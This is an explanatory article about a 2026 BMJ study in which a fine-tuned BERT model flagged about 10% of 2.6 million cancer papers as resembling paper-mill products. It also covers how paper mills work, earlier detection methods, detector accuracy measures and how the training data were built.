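# The QUT-led screen that flagged over 250,000 cancer papers as possible paper-mill products

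## Paper mills and why cancer research attracts them

A paper mill is a business that produces research manuscripts, often fabricated, and sells them or their authorship to researchers. In January 2026, *The BMJ* published *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, in which Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on retracted paper-mill articles and ran it over the titles and abstracts of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. Baptiste Scancar, the first author, and David Causeur work in Rennes, France; Adrian Barnett, the corresponding author, works at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia; and Jennifer Byrne is a molecular oncologist in Sydney. In the announcement by QUT (2026), Barnett called the tool a "scientific spam filter". A flag means that a paper's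 wording is close to that of known mill products, but it does not prove that a mill wrote the paper.

### What the mills sell, and who buys

The simplest product is a place on the author list of somebody else's paper. The price usually depends on the journal's prestige and the buyer's position in the list (Bishop, 2026, *Paper Mills*). Other customers buy a dataset to write up themselves, or a finished manuscript for a whole team. A mill may also sell citations, by citing a client's paper in the manuscripts it writes for others. Much of this account comes from *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022), which often uses the word "alleged" because few people have studied these businesses directly.

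Paper mills' buyers are people who must publish but cannot easily do so. Hospital doctors in China are the best-documented case. In August 2020, Beijing's municipal health authority published a rule requiring attending physicians to have at least two first-author papers to become deputy chief physician, and three to become chief physician (Else and Van Noorden, *The fight against fake-paper factories that churn out sham science*, *Nature*, 2021, quoted in Murrell, *No Joke*, 2021). "Without papers, you don't get a promotion," a junior doctor wrote in a message that Coda Story printed. Doctors must meet such rules while treating patients. In the South China Morning Post's *China's booming grubby business of doctoring peer reviews for medics and scientists*, an ophthalmologist at a public hospital in Shanghai complained that long hours and teaching left little time for papers.

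The results are visible in hospitals' retraction rates. Between 2014 and 2024 journals retracted more than 5% of the articles from Jining First People's Hospital, about 50 times the global average, according to an analysis by *Nature*'s news team summarised in VOA's *Why is so much 'academic misconduct' found at Chinese hospitals?* The Chinese government banned cash rewards for publications in 2020, according to *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a review of research on brain haemorrhage. From June 2021 to March 2022 it also named more than 600 medical workers with links to some 520 faked papers, as the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *Hundreds of Fake Medical Research Papers Published in Recent Months, Authorities Say* (2022). Promotion rules are probably harder to fix, since doctors who lose the bonuses still need papers to be promoted.

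The incentive also exists outside China. In *Reliability of Medical Journals from Pakistan*, Jawaid, Akhtar and Jawaid (2024) say that buying and selling authorship is very common in Pakistan, and they blame the same kind of promotion requirement. The researcher Anna Abalkina investigated a Russian mill that sold publications to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries.

### Five papers on one gene

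Byrne came across the problem while reading about TPD52L2, a gene she had cloned some twenty years earlier. The gene is active in breast cancer and one form of leukaemia, and since 1998 about one paper a year had dealt with it. Then five appeared in less than twelve months, as Byrne, Grima and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Possibility of Systematic Research Fraud Targeting Under-Studied Human Genes*. Each described the effects of silencing the gene in cells from a single type of cancer: breast, stomach, brain, liver or mouth. "At first I thought it was the same paper," Byrne said in the Blue Mountains Gazette's *Sydney cancer scientist's work on research fraud lands her top accolade*.

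The errors in the papers were more troubling than their similarity. A knockdown experiment, which silences a gene, compares two batches of cells. One batch receives a short piece of RNA whose sequence matches the gene and shuts it down. The other, the control, receives a sequence that should match no human gene. The University of Sydney's *Super sleuth questions cancer research papers* (2017) describes the same sequence being used for both. The two batches should then have behaved identically, but the results differed, so nobody can have done the experiment as described.

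Byrne and Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, looked for papers like the five. They found 48 highly similar knockdown papers, all by investigators in China. Thirty of them wrongly used the same TPD52L2 sequence as a control. By early 2019 journals had retracted 14 of the 48. According to one retraction notice, the authors had outsourced the experiments to a biotechnology company, which was a clue to where the papers came from. Byrne wrote in The Cancer Researcher's *The F-word, or how to fight fires in the research literature* (2020) that she had started thinking about paper mills "by accident". The subject became her main work. She closed her cancer laboratory in 2017 because the genes she studied had become targets of fake papers, according to Frederik Joelving, Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac in GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*.

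### From template to journal

Nobody has published an insider account covering every stage of a mill manuscript's production. The most detailed reconstruction is the "theme and variations" model, which Byrne and colleagues inferred in 2019 from the features of the knockdown papers.

In that model, the mill picks a little-studied gene as its theme. Its staff write a manuscript about knocking down the gene in one cancer, then reuse the text as a template for the same gene in other cancers. They can then repeat the process with another gene. They can produce the data without a laboratory by typing plausible growth curves into a spreadsheet and taking pictures of stained cells or protein bands from a bank of stock images. An in-house list of RNA sequences would explain why one wrong sequence recurs across so many papers. Byrne and colleagues also suspect that different people assemble the figures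 and the text, since the two often don't match.

Papers written from the same template repeat its mistakes. In Scientific American's *For Sale*, the researcher Filion describes medical papers with almost identical titles that all refer to "Begger's funnel plot". No such test exists, and the name seems to combine those of two real tests, Begg's and Egger's. Filion found it hard to believe that 28 people had invented it independently.

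The mill then has to sell the manuscript. A version about colorectal cancer suits gastroenterologists, and one about glioma suits neurosurgeons. Because each version goes to a different team, the versions share no authors, so editors lose the easiest sign of duplicated work.

Mills reportedly handle submission too. They can send sibling manuscripts to different journals so that no editor sees two. They can also send one manuscript to several journals at once and take the first acceptance, which wastes the time of reviewers at the other journals. Multiple submission alone is weak evidence of a mill, though. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents*, a survey in southwest China, found that 50.6% of the residents admitted to it.

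Peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a manuscript before the journal accepts it, is supposed to stop such papers, but a convincing fake may pass. Where a journal lets authors suggest reviewers, a mill can supply false names and addresses. In April 2017 Springer Nature announced the retraction of 107 papers from the journal *Tumor Biology* because their authors had invented contact details for reviewers, as Caixin reported in *Retraction of Cancer Papers Highlights Corruption in Chinese Academia* (2017). Publishing agents, or the authors themselves under assumed names, had written most of the reviews, according to the South China Morning Post's *486 face punishment for links to China's fake research paper scandal*.

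Editors can also be involved with paper mills. Bishop says a China-based organisation offered the researcher Csaba Szabo money for help with publishing. Szabo played along to learn how it operated, and could have made thousands of dollars. Bishop thinks the easiest route is for a mill to get its own person appointed as an editor.

### Why molecular cancer research is exposed

Humans have about 40,000 genes, including those that do not code for proteins, and researchers have concentrated on a small minority of them. Each neglected gene is a gap that a paper can claim to fill, and the same gene can be studied in many types of cancer. Studying 40,000 genes in ten cancer types gives 400,000 possible topics, even before combining genes. Human genes therefore suit the strategy Byrne described in her 2020 essay, where she imagined running a paper mill. She would hide its output by publishing on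 many obscure topics, under many authors' names, in many minor journals and over many years.

The experiments are also easy to invent. A knockdown paper typically reports a standard series of tests of whether the cells still multiply, form colonies and survive, and each test yields a small set of numbers or a few pictures. Doing this work honestly can take years of funding applications, approvals and repeated experiments, but it can be faked with basic text and image software. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that fabricating genome-wide data, by contrast, takes about as much effort as collecting them, which gives mills a good reason to stay with single genes.

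Paper mills must still get past reviewers, but a little-studied gene has few experts. An editor who cannot find one will turn to people who know the techniques, which look normal. Even a careful reader will probably miss a wrong sequence. In *Written testimony of Jennifer Anne Byrne PhD* (2022), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Byrne compared sequences to barcodes, which humans cannot read but a suitable detector can verify.

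Retractions fit this explanation reasonably well. In March 2022 Byrne and colleagues found 204 retraction notices for cancer papers that mentioned a paper mill, an undisclosed third party or the sale of the article. Of the retracted papers, 167 (82%) named human genes in their titles. Some of that concentration may reflect where people looked, since gene papers had first made editors and researchers suspicious.

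### How the trade came to light

International attention to paper mills began with an undercover investigation by the journal *Science*. For five months, its reporters posed as students and scientists and asked 27 Chinese agencies to sell them authorship or write them a paper. Only five refused. *China's Publication Bazaar* (Hvistendahl, 2013) reported fees from $1,600 to $26,300. The highest fee was more than some assistant professors in China earned in a year.

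Hvistendahl also followed one cancer paper from offer to publication. An agent for the company Wanfang Huizhi offered a place as co-first author on a study of drug resistance in cancer cells for 90,000 yuan ($14,800). Weeks later the study appeared in the *International Journal of Biochemistry & Cell Biology*, and the journal's inquiry found that the author list had gained four names and lost two. The authors denied knowing of any payment, and the company's manager denied that it sold authorship. The changes to the list closely match the offer, but no one produced a record of payment.

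Once such a paper is in print, the main remedy is retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Retraction Watch, a non-profit group that reports on retractions, keeps a public database of them. Its staff tag each entry with reasons, which have included "Paper Mill" since 2021. They work mainly from the journal's notice, which may contain only a euphemism such as "third party editing service", so the tag partly depends on their interpretation. They also consult the lists of integrity sleuths, who look for signs of fraud in published papers. Many sleuths are volunteers, and many post their findings on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research.

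Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske of Wayne State University in Detroit based experiments on a 2018 paper about a molecule in prostate cancer but could not find the link it described. Zielske then noticed that two graphs, supposedly of different cell lines, were identical. He posted his doubts anonymously on PubPeer in 2020 and wrote to the editor, and the journal retracted the paper, as GIJN recounts.

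Meanwhile, journals began retracting papers in batches. In January 2021, Laura Fisher, executive editor of *RSC Advances*, retracted 68 papers that had similar charts and titles, although their authors had no institution in common. *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues, 2022) made the first general count of paper-mill retractions. It covered every paper tagged "Paper Mill" in the Retraction Watch database up to 26 June 2022 and recorded each one's journal, author affiliations and citations.

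The oldest of the 1,182 retracted paper-mill papers dated from 2004, but the first retraction came only in 2016. In 2021, paper-mill papers made up 772 of 3,544 retractions, or 21.8%. Authors from Chinese institutions wrote 96.8% of the papers, and the first author listed a hospital affiliation in 76.9%. Fifteen journals published more than two thirds of them. The median citation count was 11, and half the papers were retracted at least 891 days after publication.

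These figures cover only the paper-mill papers that were detected. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues warn that undetected ones may look quite different, and the same caution applies to a model trained on retracted papers.

After buying a smaller publisher, Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers from Hindawi's journals over two years and closed 19 of the journals. That is about nine times as many papers as Candal-Pedreira and colleagues had found in the entire record up to mid-2022. Joelving, Labbé and Cabanac put Wiley's total at more than 11,300.

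### The terms for judging a detector

A model that flags papers can make two kinds of error, which are named as in medical testing. It can flag a genuine paper (a false positive) or miss a paper-mill product (a false negative). In one test, Scancar and colleagues used 551 papers that they had kept out of training. The 276 cases had the "Paper Mill" tag, and the 275 controls were papers they presumed to be genuine.

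| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases (paper-mill papers) | 239 | 37 | 276 |
| Controls (presumed genuine) | 12 | 263 | 275 |

The model flagged 12 of the 275 genuine control papers (false positives) and missed 37 of the 276 paper-mill papers (false negatives). Its sensitivity, the share of paper-mill papers it flagged, was 87% (239 of 276). Its specificity, the share of genuine papers it left unflagged, was 96% (263 of 275).

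The share of flagged papers that come from paper mills is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the true share of paper-mill papers in the literature. It was high in the test, at 95% (239 of 251 flags), because half the papers were cases by design. Nobody knows the prevalence in cancer research. If it were 10%, then among 1,000 papers the model would flag about 87 of the 100 from mills and about 39 of the 900 genuine ones. Only 87 of those 126 flags would be correct, which is the positive predictive value of roughly 0.7 that Scancar and colleagues give for that assumption.

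## How paper-mill papers were detected before this study, 2017 to 2025

Researchers had been looking for paper-mill products for almost a decade before the cancer screen. Most early methods search a whole paper for one kind of fault, such as a wrong gene sequence or a reused image. Later methods compare only titles and abstracts, which is much faster but gives weaker evidence about any single paper.

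### Near-identical knockdown papers

The 48 similar knockdown papers were found using both software and close reading. *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments* (Byrne and Labbé, online 2016, print 2017) measured how alike two papers were by their "intertextual distance". The distance is 0 if two texts use the same words equally often, and 1 if they have no words in common.

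As a baseline, they measured 4,094 papers from one medical journal. The average distance between papers was 0.65, and only 1% of distances fell below 0.55. Among 15 suspicious knockdown papers, the average was 0.44. They then took 88 papers that PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, listed as similar to one of the five TPD52L2 papers. They inspected those closest to the suspicious 15 and found nine more of the same type. The figures often came in the same order, with bold lettering in a font like Times New Roman, although the authors had no apparent connection.

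A Google Scholar search for the recurring RNA sequence was more productive, finding it in 26 papers besides the original five. Two were behind a paywall. The other 24 dealt with 17 genes, and all 24 wrongly used the sequence as a control.

A low distance between two texts is weak evidence on its own, because honest authors also repeat each other's phrases when they describe a standard experiment. Byrne and Labbé thought it dangerous to rely on automated tools alone, and they inspected the papers themselves. Inspecting them by hand limited how many they could cover, and they did not attempt an exhaustive search.

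### Checking gene sequences

A wrong sequence is firmer evidence, because anyone can look it up. In the breast cancer paper among the original five, for example, the researchers had to measure how much TPD52L2 RNA remained in the cells to show that they had silenced the gene. They used RT-PCR, which makes many copies of a chosen gene's RNA so that it can be measured. The experimenter chooses the gene by adding primers, short pieces of DNA that match it.

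The authors printed their primer sequences and said that these matched TPD52L2. Byrne and Labbé ran the sequences through Blastn, a program that searches a database of known sequences, and found a perfect match to a different gene, ANLN. The authors reported that they had silenced TPD52L2, but the experiment as described would have measured ANLN and could not have shown whether the silencing had worked.

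Because checking every sequence by hand is slow, Labbé, Grima and colleagues built a program called Seek & Blastn, described in *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* (2019). It extracts each sequence from a paper along with the claim made about it, runs Blastn on the sequence, and flags any conflict between the result and the claim. On the 48 knockdown papers used to develop it, the program flagged all 38 with a wrong sequence and only one without. On 155 less uniform papers, it flagged 31 of the 39 with errors, but also 40 that had none.

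Many of those false positives arose because the program misread a gene's name or the authors' claim, or failed to recognise a sequence from another species. The program could detect when a sequence that should have matched a human gene matched none, but it could not automatically flag a match to the wrong gene, so a person still had to catch errors like the one with the ANLN primers.

Park, West and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, combined the program with hand checking on a larger scale. They screened more than 11,700 papers, checked the 3,423 that the program flagged, and confirmed wrong sequences in 712. At least one wrong sequence appeared in 1.0% to 4.2% of each year's papers in *Gene* from 2012 to 2018, and in 8.3% to 12.6% in *Oncology Reports* from 2014 to 2018. They had chosen both journals because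 papers with wrong sequences had already been found there, so neither rate can be generalized to the whole literature. Errors also appeared in more prominent journals. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* lists 91 affected papers in *Molecular Cancer* and 21 in *Oncogene*.

It is much less clear how many of these papers came from mills. Labbé and colleagues expected many wrong sequences to be unintentional. About a fifth of the wrong PCR primers that Park and colleagues found matched the right gene in the wrong species, usually rat or mouse, which looks like a mistake an honest laboratory could make. They also found that the main gene in a problematic paper had a median of 167 papers in PubMed, compared with 31 for human genes in general, which fits poorly with the idea that mills prefer neglected genes. Either mills had moved on to better-known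 genes, or many of the errors have other causes.

The method also misses paper-mill papers that copy their sequences correctly or cover topics that need none. Journals had retracted only 11 of the 712 papers, so a model trained on retracted papers would have very few of the 712 in its training data.

### Cell lines and images

Cancer researchers often experiment on cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories grow and share. Many lines each descend from a single patient's tumour. Specialists keep lists of lines that turned out to be contaminated or to come from a different tissue than believed, and Seek & Blastn compares the cell line names in a paper with such a list. In 2014 Amanda Capes-Davis, an expert on checking the identity of cell lines, pointed out a misidentified line in one of the five TPD52L2 papers. The journal retracted the paper in 2016, giving the misidentified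 line as the reason.

Cell-line names that appear in no register or catalogue are harder to assess, because nobody can establish what the cells were. Such a name may be invented or just misspelled. Honest laboratories also use misidentified lines unknowingly, so a bad cell line is better evidence that a paper is unreliable than that a mill wrote it. Scancar and colleagues later used 873 papers with wrong sequences or cell lines to test their model further.

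Duplicated images are harder to explain innocently, at least when they appear in papers by unconnected teams. According to Chemistry World, two groups of sleuths found more than 700 papers with professionally manipulated images in early 2020. The image specialist Elisabeth Bik thought there could be ten times as many.

The largest study of shared images, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), was led from Northwestern University in Illinois. It collected PubPeer reports of the same image appearing in more than one paper and linked each pair of papers that shared an image. The resulting network had 2,213 papers and 4,188 links, and it fell into 20 separate groups, the largest with 622 papers. Within these groups, closely linked papers tended to come from the same few years and publishers, as one would expect if a mill illustrated a whole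 batch from one bank of images and placed the batch with a few journals. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers.

This approach depends on somebody noticing the image and reporting it. Richardson and colleagues also left out groups of fewer than 30 papers, so small operations would not appear. The approach misses any mill that makes a new image for every paper.

### Odd phrases and author details

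Some writers disguise copied text by running it through software that replaces words with synonyms. The software also replaces technical terms, which produces "tortured phrases" such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer. The Problematic Paper Screener, which Guillaume Cabanac developed, searches 130 million papers every week for nine kinds of clue, including these phrases (GIJN describes the system).

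Tortured phrases can also point to problems across whole venues. Using the screener's data, Richardson and colleagues found 183 conferences of the engineering association IEEE with unusually many affected papers. At least seven conference series, each lasting three years or more, had unusually many every year. The phrases take little effort to find and are easy for a reader to confirm, but they only reveal badly paraphrased text, so they can't be used to detect a fluent template about a gene.

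Author details are even easier to check. In 2023 Sabel and colleagues, one of whom edited a biomedical journal, proposed flagging any paper whose corresponding author gives a private email address and works at a hospital. The idea came from a questionnaire they sent to authors about 44 neurology papers that an editor found suspicious and 48 that seemed normal. It asked for the original data, among other things. Only 45% of the first group replied, compared with 96% of the second, and the differences between the groups suggested which details to check.

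The two-part rule caught 86% of 400 papers treated as known fakes, about the same sensitivity as the later cancer model. But it also flagged 44% of 400 presumed genuine papers from the same journals, a specificity of 56%. An honest hospital doctor who used a private email address would be flagged. Adding a third criterion, whether a paper cited many other flagged papers, raised the sensitivity to 90% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 37%.

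The two-part rule flagged 110 of 1,000 papers, or 11%, and from this Sabel and colleagues estimated that there were about 150,000 potential fakes among the 1.33 million biomedical papers of 2020. But the 11% cannot be converted into a share of fake papers, because nobody knows how often the rule flags genuine papers in the wider literature. In the test, it flagged 44% of genuine papers. At that rate, it should flag at least 44% of any collection, even one with no fakes. Since it flagged only 11%, false alarms must be much rarer in the wider literature than in the test, where the genuine papers came from journals that had also published fakes.

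### Comparing titles and abstracts

Adam Day, director of the London company Clear Skies, took an approach closer to that of the cancer screen. His Papermill Alarm is a machine-learning program trained on known paper-mill articles. According to Chemistry World, it compares the style of a new manuscript's title and abstract with theirs, but it cannot determine whether a particular paper is fabricated.

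Day first reported that 1% of the papers in PubMed resembled mill products. GIJN quotes his later estimate of up to 2% of all scientific works published in 2022 and about 3% in biology and medicine. He thought the share might be much larger in some subfields, such as cancer. Outsiders cannot easily measure the program's sensitivity or specificity because it is a commercial product.

A public study soon gave some support to Day's suspicion about cancer. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) mapped nearly 21 million PubMed abstracts. A version of BERT trained on biomedical papers turned each abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for abstracts with similar content. A second program then placed each abstract as a point on a flat map, keeping related ones near each other.

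The team marked 11,756 retracted papers on the map. These clustered in a few areas, especially research on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNAs, which are short RNA molecules that regulate genes. In one small area, 45 of 422 papers had been retracted. The team picked 25 of the remaining papers at random and found that they had similar titles, structures and figures. Authors from Chinese hospitals had written 24 of the 25.

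The hand check is suggestive, but papers on the same narrow topic will look alike anyway, and the team had no comparison group. Better evidence came later, when the Retraction Watch database became freely available. It contained another 3,572 retracted papers that PubMed had not marked, most of them in the same suspicious areas. Richardson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted retractions by field. The rate peaked at about 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer but was about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Both results partly reflect where people had looked for fraud.

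The map also distorts the distances between abstracts, because it reduces the 768 numbers that represent each one to two. Only 6.2% of an abstract's nearest neighbours remain its nearest neighbours on the map. Editors can therefore use the map to find a suspicious region, but not to judge a single paper.

Other researchers trained models to identify papers retracted for any reason. In *Predicting retracted research*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) used 9,028 papers, half of them retracted and the other half from the same journals and years. The models received each paper's title and abstract, along with details such as the first author, country and number of citations. The best model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, classified 68.2% of papers correctly, compared with 60.9% for BERT and 50% for guessing. Two commercial chatbot models, used without further training, classified every paper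 as not retracted.

The task probably explains much of this weak performance. Journals retract papers for many reasons, including honest mistakes and plagiarism, and these papers may share nothing that shows in their abstracts. BERT did far better in the later test by Scancar and colleagues, where every case had the "Paper Mill" tag.

Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, also aimed to detect retractions of every kind, but gave their model more information. They trained it on 10,000 biomedical papers and added ratings of the reputation of the authors, their institutions and the journal. They excluded papers on breast, lung, ovarian and colorectal cancer from training and used them for testing. They reported the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. It averaged 76.2 across the four cancer sets and one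 general set, with a high of 82.3 for lung cancer.

Without the reputation ratings, the average fell to 66.5. The ratings also made the model less fair. The team found signs of bias linked to low journal reputation in 46% of the papers they examined, and every remedy they tried lowered the F1 score. Retracted papers made up 25% to 39% of the cancer sets, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong in the ordinary literature, where they are rarer.

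Pub-Guard-LLM and the best model in Fletcher and Stevenson's test both build on small language models from 2024, although the figures for Pub-Guard-LLM come from a 2026 revision of its paper. A newer model might well do better on the same papers.

### Why the estimates of scale differ

The published figures look like rival answers to one question, but they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
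|---|---|---|
| Day, in GIJN | Works from 2022 that resemble mill products | Up to 2% overall; about 3% in biology and medicine |
| Park and colleagues | Papers with a wrong gene sequence | 1.0–4.2% a year in *Gene*; 8.3–12.6% in *Oncology Reports* |
| Sabel and colleagues | Papers with a private email address and a hospital affiliation | 11% |
| Analysis of six publishers, in GIJN | Suspect manuscripts among 53,000 submissions | 2–46%, depending on the journal |
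| Richardson and colleagues | Published papers on experts' lists of suspected mill products | 32,786 papers |

Percentages based on submissions are a poor guide to published papers, since journals reject many manuscripts and mills may send the same one to several journals. Figures from publishers' own screening tools are also based on submissions. The other percentages are flagging rates, which differ from the true share of fakes by an unknown amount. A detector with a specificity of 97% would flag 3% of a literature that contained no fakes. Day's 3% may still be about right, but it can't be confirmed from the flagging rate alone.

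The expert lists have the opposite weakness, because they contain only papers that somebody has found. Richardson and colleagues calculated that the number of suspected mill papers was doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years. They acknowledge that some of this growth could come from more people looking. To estimate how many papers remained undetected, the team modelled how quickly suspicious papers came to light and concluded that the true number might be 100 times what they had identified, according to The New York Times (2025). Multiplying their list by 100 would give more than three million papers, whereas the highest estimate that GIJN mentions is several hundred thousand.

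The Northwestern team's findings about organised networks make such extrapolation risky. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, the team identified 45 editors with unusual records, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those later retracted. A high share was to be expected, because the team chose these editors largely for their retractions. The stronger evidence is that 25 of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and that one group of editors sent most of their own submissions to each other. A journal that uncovers such a group may retract many papers at once, but a similar group elsewhere adds no retractions to the count until somebody investigates it.

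Networks can also move to different journals. A business called ARDA guaranteed publication in the journals listed on its website, which numbered 14 in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a large index of journals, dropped some of them for 2020 or 2021, ARDA removed them from the site and added others. An estimate based on journals already known to have a problem would miss the replacements.

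### No public test for cancer research

By 2025 nobody had published a test that could be run over the whole cancer literature. Checking sequences and images by hand was too slow for millions of papers. Papermill Alarm was fast enough but proprietary, and Chen and colleagues noted that many other detectors were too. They had tested their own open model on four cancers, but had trained it on retractions of every kind and on no papers about those four cancers. There was still no public model that was trained specifically on paper-mill articles about cancer and needed only the titles and abstracts available free on PubMed.

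## How the detector was built and trained in 2025

Scancar and colleagues set out to build such a model for cancer research. They hypothesized that a mill that reuses a template for the body of a paper probably reuses one for the title and abstract too, and that the template will suit a particular field and type of article. A model trained on one type of article from one field should therefore find a clearer pattern than a general model would.

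### Reducing PubMed to cancer papers

In March 2025 the team downloaded all of PubMed, more than 38 million records. They cleaned it using the method that González-Márquez and colleagues had developed for their map of biomedical abstracts, dropping any record whose abstract was missing, cut short, unpunctuated or not in English. Unfinished abstracts had otherwise clustered together on the map, whatever their subject, because they all lacked an ending. A fraud detector could also pick up accidental features like this.

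The team also removed very short and very long abstracts. The *BMJ* article gives the limits as 250 and 4,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. The unit was probably characters, which the mapmakers used for the same limits. An abstract of 250 tokens has roughly 150 to 200 words, so a minimum that high would have removed many ordinary abstracts, but the team says that under 1% fell outside the limits.

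| Filter | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Full PubMed download | More than 38 million |
| Usable English abstract, published 1975–2025 | 24.8 million |
| Published 1999–2024, duplicates removed | 20.2 million |
| Original journal articles only | 17.4 million |
| At least one cancer keyword in the title or abstract | 2,647,471 |

The team kept only original articles, excluding literature reviews, clinical trials, retraction notices and corrections. Paper mills may well produce reviews and trial reports, but the team expected these to follow different templates and so need separate models. The 9.87% of papers that the model flagged is therefore a share of original articles only.

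The team found the cancer papers by searching for 39 keywords adapted from PubMed's subject headings and US National Cancer Institute terminology. Some were general, such as "cancer", "tumour" and "chemotherapy", and others named a disease, such as "melanoma" or "glioma". The search also matched parts of words, so "sarcoma" found papers on osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. The papers came from 11,632 journals.

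The team accepted that some papers in the corpus would not be about cancer. For example, some arthritis papers presumably matched the term "tumor" because they mention tumor necrosis factor, a protein involved in inflammation.

### The cases

In June 2025 the Retraction Watch database recorded 64,457 retractions. After removing papers that were not in PubMed and entries that were not retractions, the team found 5,657 papers tagged "Paper Mill". Of these, 2,270 (40%) were in the cancer corpus, which fits the view that mills favour cancer research. The team discarded 68 of the 2,270 because PubMed had replaced their abstracts with retraction notices, and a model trained on them would have learned to recognise those notices. That left 2,202 papers.

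The cases date from 2007 to 2024 and peak in 2022. Wiley published the most, through Hindawi, followed by Spandidos Publications and Informa. Authors at Chinese institutions wrote a large share. The titles often mention lung cancer, microRNAs or long non-coding RNAs, which do not code for proteins.

The cases include only papers that journals happened to catch, and a few mills may account for a large share of them because of mass retractions like Hindawi's. Some cases may not come from mills, because the tag depends on how Retraction Watch's staff read each notice. The team assumed that every label was correct but acknowledged that some probably were not.

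### The controls

Genuine papers are harder to collect than mill papers because no database certifies papers as genuine. If 10% of cancer papers came from mills, a random sample of 2,202 controls would include about 220 mill papers, and the model would learn to treat their wording as genuine. The team therefore took its controls from journals and countries where it expected very few mill papers.

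| Controls | Number | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from Chinese institutions in *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal* | 101 | So that the model would not treat Chinese authors' English as a sign of a mill |
| Highly cited papers from Taiwan | 600 | Most people there speak Mandarin, but the corpus had only one paper-mill retraction from Taiwan |
| Random papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway | About a third | The database had no paper-mill retractions from these countries |
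| Random papers in the same four journals by authors elsewhere | About a third | The journals are among the most highly cited |

In June 2025 the team also looked up every control on PubPeer and removed any with a reported problem. Most papers have no comments on PubPeer, so a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that a paper is genuine. Scancar and colleagues describe the controls as proxies for quality research rather than as verified genuine papers.

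More seriously, the cases and controls differ in many ways besides fraud. Editors at *Cell* choose ambitious biology and polish the abstracts, whereas many of the cases are routine gene studies from much less selective journals. A model could separate the two groups fairly well by recognising topic or house style.

Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, reduced this problem when they trained similar detectors on retracted papers from all fields of research. Like Scancar and colleagues, they used highly cited papers as controls, but they matched them to the retracted papers by year and broad field. Scancar and colleagues describe no such matching, and they concede that their choice of controls may exaggerate the contrast between genuine and fabricated text, which could make subtler fakes harder to detect. Critics later objected in particular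 to how few of the controls came from China.

### Dividing the papers

The team randomly divided the 4,404 labelled papers (2,202 cases and 2,202 controls) into three sets, each with equal numbers of cases and controls.

| Set | Share | Cases | Controls | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 1,541 | 1,541 | Adjusting the model |
| Optimisation | 17.5% | 385 | 386 | Choosing among versions of the model |
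| Internal validation | 12.5% | 276 | 275 | Testing the final model |

The optimisation set has to be separate from the test set. When a team tries many versions of a detector and keeps the one that scores best, part of that score comes from luck on the papers used to choose it. The score is therefore too high, and the team can only measure the detector fairly on papers it didn't use to make the choice.

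The team assigned whole papers to the training and test sets, so sentences from one abstract could not appear in both. But two papers written from the same template could still be split between the sets, which would make the test easier than one on an unfamiliar mill's output.

For a second test, the team set aside 3,094 suspected mill papers from lists that integrity sleuths had compiled online, mostly based on manipulated images. It removed any that were also among the Retraction Watch cases. The 3,100 controls for this test came from the three Nordic countries and the four elite journals.

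### How BERT turns a sentence into a probability

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The version used for the cancer screen has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model works.

The program first divides a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps a common word as a single token and splits a rarer one, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The team used the "uncased" version, which ignores capital letters. The program then converts each token into a list of 768 numbers that also reflects the token's position in the text.

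These lists pass through 12 layers of calculation. Each layer updates every token's numbers using those of all the other tokens, before and after it. The word "expression" therefore ends up with different numbers in "gene expression" and "facial expression". Many other language models, including the early GPT model that Devlin and colleagues used for comparison, use only the preceding words.

BERT learned general English through pre-training on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. In the main exercise, the program selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the surrounding text. Given "my dog is" and a gap, the model might have to predict "hairy". In a second exercise, it had to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither exercise needs human labels, because the answers are already in the text.

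A second stage of training, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to a particular task and needs labelled examples. The program puts a special marker at the start of every text, and the marker's final 768 numbers serve as a summary of the whole. For the cancer detector, the team added a small classification layer, which turns this summary into two scores, *a* for "paper mill" and *b* for "genuine". The standard formula converts them into a probability between 0 and 1:

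p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Training then penalises the model for giving the correct label a low probability. The penalty is −ln(p) for a sentence from a case and −ln(1 − p) for one from a control. For a sentence from a retracted mill paper, the penalty is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and about 1.6 if p is 0.2. After each small batch of examples, the program adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty.

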